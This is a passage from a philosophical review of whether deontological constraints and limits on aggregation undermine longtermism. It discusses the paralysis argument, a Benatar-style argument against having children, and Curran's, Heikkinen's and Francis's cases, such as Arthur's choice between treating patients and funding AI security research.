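O'Brien's suggestion avoids paralysis, but only for people willing to accept these verdicts. Chappell guesses that most deontologists are not, since they also want to forbid running over the person on the path. He suspects that our intuitions about constraints depend mostly on how vivid a harm is, and distant victims whom nobody can identify are the least vivid. If vividness is not a good reason to count some harms more than others, then constraints against vivid harms are in doubt too.

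### The comparison with having children

The HBA also threatens to rule out having children. D'Alessandro sets out an argument for this conclusion, adapted from David Benatar, the best-known defender of anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children. A child will experience both pain and pleasure, and by having the child you help to cause both. On the HBA, you may cause harm only if the benefits are much greater. The good in a typical life is not that much greater than the bad, so you may not have children. Unlike Benatar's argument, this version does not need the claim that most lives are very bad.

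Few deontologists accept the conclusion, and critics have used this against the paralysis argument. If having children is permissible, the asymmetry may be weaker than the argument needs, or the benefits of ordinary acts may be greater. Suppose that a typical life contains three times as much good as bad. Having a child is then wrong if *k* = 5 but permissible if *k* = 2.

A weaker asymmetry does not solve the driving problem, however, because any *k* above 1 still leaves a deficit there. The fact that most of the new people will have good lives does not help much either, since other people would have had lives about as good if you had stayed at home, and bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing it. A child's pleasures can also compensate that child for its pains, whereas sparing some people a crash cannot compensate the victims of a different one. The comparison gives deontologists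 another reason to think that the paralysis argument fails, but it does not identify which step is mistaken.

### A life devoted to the future

MacAskill and Mogensen instead recommend accepting the argument's reasoning and changing what we do with our lives. In the argument, the foreseeable benefit of acting is small, such as groceries, and the unforeseeable effects are enormous. But if you work to prevent an engineered pandemic or limit climate change, the benefit you aim at is also enormous and might justify the accidental harm.

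This way out permits only acts that serve the long-run future. You could presumably still buy food if you needed it to keep working, but not go to the cinema for fun. "Your every motion must be at the service of posterity", MacAskill and Mogensen write. Non-consequentialists have traditionally complained that consequentialism asks too much of people, and anyone who takes this way out has to drop that complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen don't mind, because they never found it convincing. They are more troubled by consequentialism's lack of constraints. But for many deontologists, the freedom to live one's own life matters as much as the ban on killing. Nye thinks it ironic that believing killing is worse than letting die should make morality so demanding.

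Whether this way out works depends on whether the benefit of reducing existential risk exceeds the penalty for the deaths you cause. MacAskill and Mogensen cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If work that achieves this also causes a million accidental deaths and prevents a million, and each death caused counts *k* = 5 times as much as each death prevented, the penalty is 4 million lives. The benefit is at least 25 times as large.

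But Bostrom's estimate implies a future of at least 10 million billion people. If even one in a million of them dies in an accident your work caused, the penalty for those 10 billion deaths is 40 billion lives, or 400 times the benefit. To avoid this result, a defender of the way out needs something like the non-identity limit on who can be harmed, but many deontologists reject the account of harm that limit depends on.

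Critics of the way out also note that a longer future may be terrible. Preventing extinction makes it possible for billions of people to flourish, but also for cruelty to continue on a vast scale for a very long time. If harm counts *k* times as much as benefit, the expected benefits of survival must be more than *k* times the expected harms to outweigh them. With *k* = 5, three units of expected benefit do not outweigh one unit of expected harm, because that harm counts as five.

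Suppose the future will be either good or equally bad. You would have to be more than 83 per cent confident that it will be good before you could work to prolong it. If the bad future would be ten times as bad as the good one is good, you would have to be more than 98 per cent confident. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about the next million years.

The objection applies mainly to work that makes the future longer. Someone could instead try to make the worst futures less likely, for example by preventing a permanent tyranny. The extra weight on harm does not count against that aim in the same way. A deontologist could also adopt Unruh's restriction, but would then not need to devote a whole life to posterity, because the trip to the supermarket would already be permissible.

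## Do small chances for many future people outweigh large benefits for a few people now?

The paralysis argument was about doing harm, but longtermism also faces an objection that is only about whom to help. Longtermists add up tiny improvements in the prospects of a vast number of future people, and many non-consequentialists think it is sometimes wrong to add up benefits in this way. If they are right, it may be impermissible to donate to longtermist work. This is a harsher conclusion than Mogensen's, which is that much of this work is optional.

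### Why some philosophers refuse to add claims up

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) introduces the issue with Late Train, a case much like Scanlon's interrupted World Cup match. A driverless train is heading for an unconscious man on the track, and a bystander can stop it only by making every passenger somewhat late. Most people think the bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are, even though enough small delays seem worse in total than one death.

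Some philosophers deny that any number of delays could be worse than a death. Curran finds this implausible and focuses instead on the claim that we ought not to let the man die to prevent the delays, even if they are worse in total. One reason is that each passenger is late only once and nobody experiences the total, so a combined complaint would not belong to any actual person. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. It also seems disrespectful to the man to weigh his life against other people's punctuality.

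Anti-aggregative views make this precise by comparing claims. You have a claim to an option if you would be better off under it, and the more you stand to gain or lose, the stronger your claim. On a fully non-aggregative view, we should compare claims one pair at a time and satisfy the strongest. Marina Moreno's *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (2022) examines a strict view of this kind and concludes that it probably does not support strong longtermism. But a strict view implies that we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from quadriplegia, which is hard to believe.

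Partially aggregative views allow weaker claims to be added together when they are relevant, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest claim against them. On Alex Voorhoeve's version, you discard the irrelevant claims and then satisfy the largest total of those that remain. Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against quadriplegia 60 and a claim against being late 0.001. The claims of ten people facing quadriplegia total 600, so you should save them rather than one person facing death. The claims of a billion late passengers would total a million, but each is too weak to count against a death, so the bystander must still stop the train.

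### Arthur's choice

Curran's main example, Catastrophic Risk, adds uncertainty. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives or fund research on AI security. The 100 million people in a country face a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation would cut it to one in two million. This would reduce the expected number of deaths from 100 to 50, so the research would save more lives in expectation than the treatment. These 100 million people are already alive, but Curran thinks most longtermist projects have the same structure because we cannot control the far future well enough to improve any one person's prospects by more than a tiny amount.

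Arthur must also decide how risk affects a claim. He can judge a choice *ex ante*, by what each particular person can expect beforehand, or *ex post*, by the claims of the people whom the outcome would harm or help, whoever they turn out to be. An earlier GPI paper, *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022), illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease unless each gets a dose. Ex ante, Bernard faces near-certain death without the medicine, while each of the others faces a one-in-five risk of the disease. Ex post, whoever would fall ill has about as strong a claim as Bernard.

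Ex ante, each of Arthur's ten patients has a far stronger claim than anyone in the country of 100 million. A strict non-aggregationist will therefore treat the patients, and so will a partial aggregationist, unless the much weaker claims of the people in the country are relevant to the patients' claims. Curran uses a *sacrifice test*, based on Voorhoeve's work, to argue that they are not. A claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant to another person's claim to avoid a greater one only if you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare them the greater. For example, you may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but you must put up with a headache to save it.

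In Risky Rescue, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road. Nobody else is nearby, and if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. So a tiny risk of death fails the test, just as a headache does.

Longtermists would do better ex post if the risks were independent, so that one person's death did not depend on anyone else's. About 100 people would then die without Arthur's donation and about 50 with it, and he could tell the ten patients that he was letting them die to save 50 others. But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone in the country or nobody, so his donation has a 99.99995 per cent chance of saving no one and a five-in-ten-million chance of saving 100 million people. Curran discounts each of the 100 million claims by that small chance, which leaves them as weak as they were ex ante.

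Curran argues that the two versions differ even though each person's risk and the expected number of lives saved are the same. On this view, an expected number matters only so far as it tracks what we can reasonably expect to happen. In the shared case, Arthur should expect to save nobody, so he has no good answer to the patients.

Many dangers are much more likely than one in a million. Curran answers that the claims are weak because we can reduce the danger so little, however great it is. Another objection is that she discounts the claims too early. If Arthur first decided which claims were relevant, all 100 million would count, because one person's death is relevant to another's. Discounting them afterwards would leave the equivalent of 50 deaths against the patients' ten.

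Curran rejects judging relevance before discounting because of a case about a new flight path over a remote island. The route would save many travellers time, but with a tiny risk that a plane falls on the island's only inhabitant. If we judged relevance first, the travellers' convenience could never count against the islander's death, and we could not open the route however small the risk.

She allows exceptions. Money left in trust might reach future people with high probability, so her argument does not apply to it. If future people will be very badly off, their claims might also deserve extra weight.

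Curran thinks someone who is sure about Late Train can conclude from her argument that beneficence does not require longtermist work, or even permit it when it competes with saving people now. She thinks the argument could also lead someone to conclude that the limits on aggregation are mistaken, if they are sure that we may guard against catastrophes. She finds both convictions plausible and suggests that perhaps no consistent moral theory can accommodate both.

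### Small benefits as well as small chances

The conflict can arise even when the outcomes are certain. In a case from Heikkinen, Lisa has $1 million that she must spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Heikkinen argues that a longtermist should choose the foundation, while anyone who limits aggregation should save the life.

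Such cases also cast doubt on the stakes-sensitivity principle, which Greaves and MacAskill use to get from a conclusion about value to one about duty. Heikkinen notes that in the examples that make the principle attractive, such as lying to save ten lives, each person who gains has at least as strong a claim as the person who loses. Suppose instead that you could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe by letting one person die. The total at stake could be enormous, but no individual claim would come close to that of the person who dies. So the examples do not show that high stakes determine what we ought to do when those stakes consist entirely of trivial claims.

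In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill objected that people can be obliged to vote, or to fight in a war, even though the expected benefit to any other individual is tiny. Heikkinen replies that on a partially aggregative view, small claims still count when they don't compete with much stronger ones, so you may have a duty to vote, but not if it means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station.

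In a second case, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would hand the money to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI. The research has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour the cash transfers because these views judge claims ex ante.

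The argument for judging claims ex ante comes from Johann Frick. In Heikkinen's simplified version, a million children will die unless you vaccinate them all. Vaccine A is 99 per cent effective, so 10,000 children will die, but nobody can tell which. Vaccine B protects everyone from the disease but kills 10,000 children who carry a particular gene, and you know who they are. The two programmes look the same ex post, since 10,000 children die under either, but ex ante every child faces a 1 per cent risk under A, while the carriers face certain death under B. Only the ex ante view explains why most people would choose A.

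Frick does not think ex ante claims are the whole of morality, however, because we would then have to save one known person rather than any number of unknown people. He thinks we also have reasons to promote well-being, which can outweigh these claims when the numbers are large enough. To keep the verdict about Sarah on this broader view, Heikkinen has to stipulate that the AI research does more expected good than the cash transfers, but not overwhelmingly more. Longtermists usually say the difference is overwhelming, and if they are right, Frick's full view may favour the research.

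Longtermists could limit their view to cases where future people's claims are about as serious as those of people alive now. They might then focus on preventing extreme suffering. But Heikkinen thinks few existing longtermist projects would qualify. Even efforts to prevent extinction might not, because they have only a small chance of success and because coming into existence may benefit a person less than escaping extreme poverty does.

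Heikkinen therefore advises longtermists to argue against limits on aggregation instead. Hayden Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* gives them some support. It presents a series of impossibility results for anyone who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson suspects that rejecting longtermism in that case has greater theoretical drawbacks than accepting it.

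### What contractualists could fund

Contractualism is a natural target for such an attack. It is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permissible under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so different people's complaints cannot be added together. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million residents of a city. An engineering project could protect them, but the same money would save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But the residents share a single risk, as in Arthur's case, so contractualism seems to require saving Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

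Curran defends disaster planning by assessing whole programmes instead of single projects. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that runs enough of them can expect to save lives somewhere. If each project has a 0.05 per cent chance of saving lives, the government would need about 1,400 independent projects for an even chance of saving anyone. With risk reductions as small as Arthur's, it would need about 1.4 million, which supports Curran's view that longtermists can't use this defence in practice. Even for disaster planning, the defence is incomplete. Curran admits that strict contractualists still could not justify a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, and that a useless project could be justified by adding it to a programme that is already justified.

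She also points out that good evacuation plans reliably save lives once a volcano erupts. The longer the period we consider, the more likely these plans are to be useful, whereas our influence on the far future does not become more certain in this way. Asteroid defence also becomes more likely to be useful over time, but if an extinction-level impact has a one-in-a-million chance per century, a deflection system would have to operate for about 70 million years to have an even chance of being useful.

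Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, recommends the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets. They judge people's claims ex ante, by how much each person's prospects would improve. Suppose that Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. They think contractualists should probably eliminate Amy's risk, although helping the others would save two lives in expectation rather than half a life. Similarly, they argue that bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than efforts to prevent extinction reduce anyone's. People not yet conceived have even weaker claims, because each of them is so unlikely ever to exist.

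This reasoning may not favour bednets as clearly as the title suggests. Suppose a net costs $5 and AMF saves a life for every $4,000 spent. Each net then lowers someone's risk of death by only about one in 800. A strict ex ante contractualist should apparently prefer a $20,000 operation for one dying patient to 4,000 nets that would save five people, but few of AMF's donors would agree.

Rethink Priorities also concedes that if AI is likely enough to cause extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive, and we can reduce that risk by enough, contractualists should prefer reducing it to fighting poverty. Fischer and a collaborator doubt that most people think both conditions are met. They also allow that a small reduction in the chance of decades of torture could give someone a stronger claim than a large reduction in the chance of an ordinary death, though they think such torture may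 be too improbable to matter.

### Whether a small risk of death is a small claim

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Tomi Francis (2024) accepts partial aggregation but argues that even a small risk of death is relevant to certain death. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Surely you should save the 800. But each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so a risk that small must be relevant to Ted's claim.

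Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die together. Each faces the same risk as before. Francis holds that the relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on whether other people have similar claims, since the point of limiting aggregation was to consider each person separately. The New Yorkers' claims therefore remain relevant, and you should protect them rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the AI research, because 50 expected lives outweigh ten.

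This does not rule out the flight path, because Francis separates a claim's power to remain relevant from its power to make other claims irrelevant. The first depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, and the second on the harm discounted by its probability. The islander's risk of death is therefore too small to make the travellers' convenience irrelevant, but it would still be relevant when weighed against someone else's certain death.

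But the view has an awkward consequence. Suppose a randomly chosen Californian will die and every Texan will get a migraine, and you can prevent the death or the migraines but not both. Each Californian's risk of death is too small to make the migraines irrelevant, so on this view, if there are enough Texans, you should prevent the migraines and let someone die. Francis reports that Joe Horton thinks any partially aggregative theory with this result is inadequate. It would be bizarre to let an unknown person die to prevent migraines, but save a known person rather than prevent any number of them. Heikkinen has Horton's work partly in mind when advising longtermists to defend full aggregation.

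Francis replies that we already treat the two cases differently. By a rough estimate, air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that we must stop making them. If production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. This shows that people react differently to known and unknown victims, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. Chappell's suspicion that vividness drives our intuitions about harm applies here too.

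Even if Francis is right, the argument supports only some longtermist projects. Lisa should still save the one life, because a minor ailment is not relevant to certain death, no matter how reliably her foundation could treat it. The case is much stronger for preventing a catastrophe that would kill future people, since those people would have claims against death. But the usual case for preventing extinction rests mainly on people who would never exist if humanity died out. A partial aggregationist could count their claims only by holding that missing out on existence is comparable to dying.
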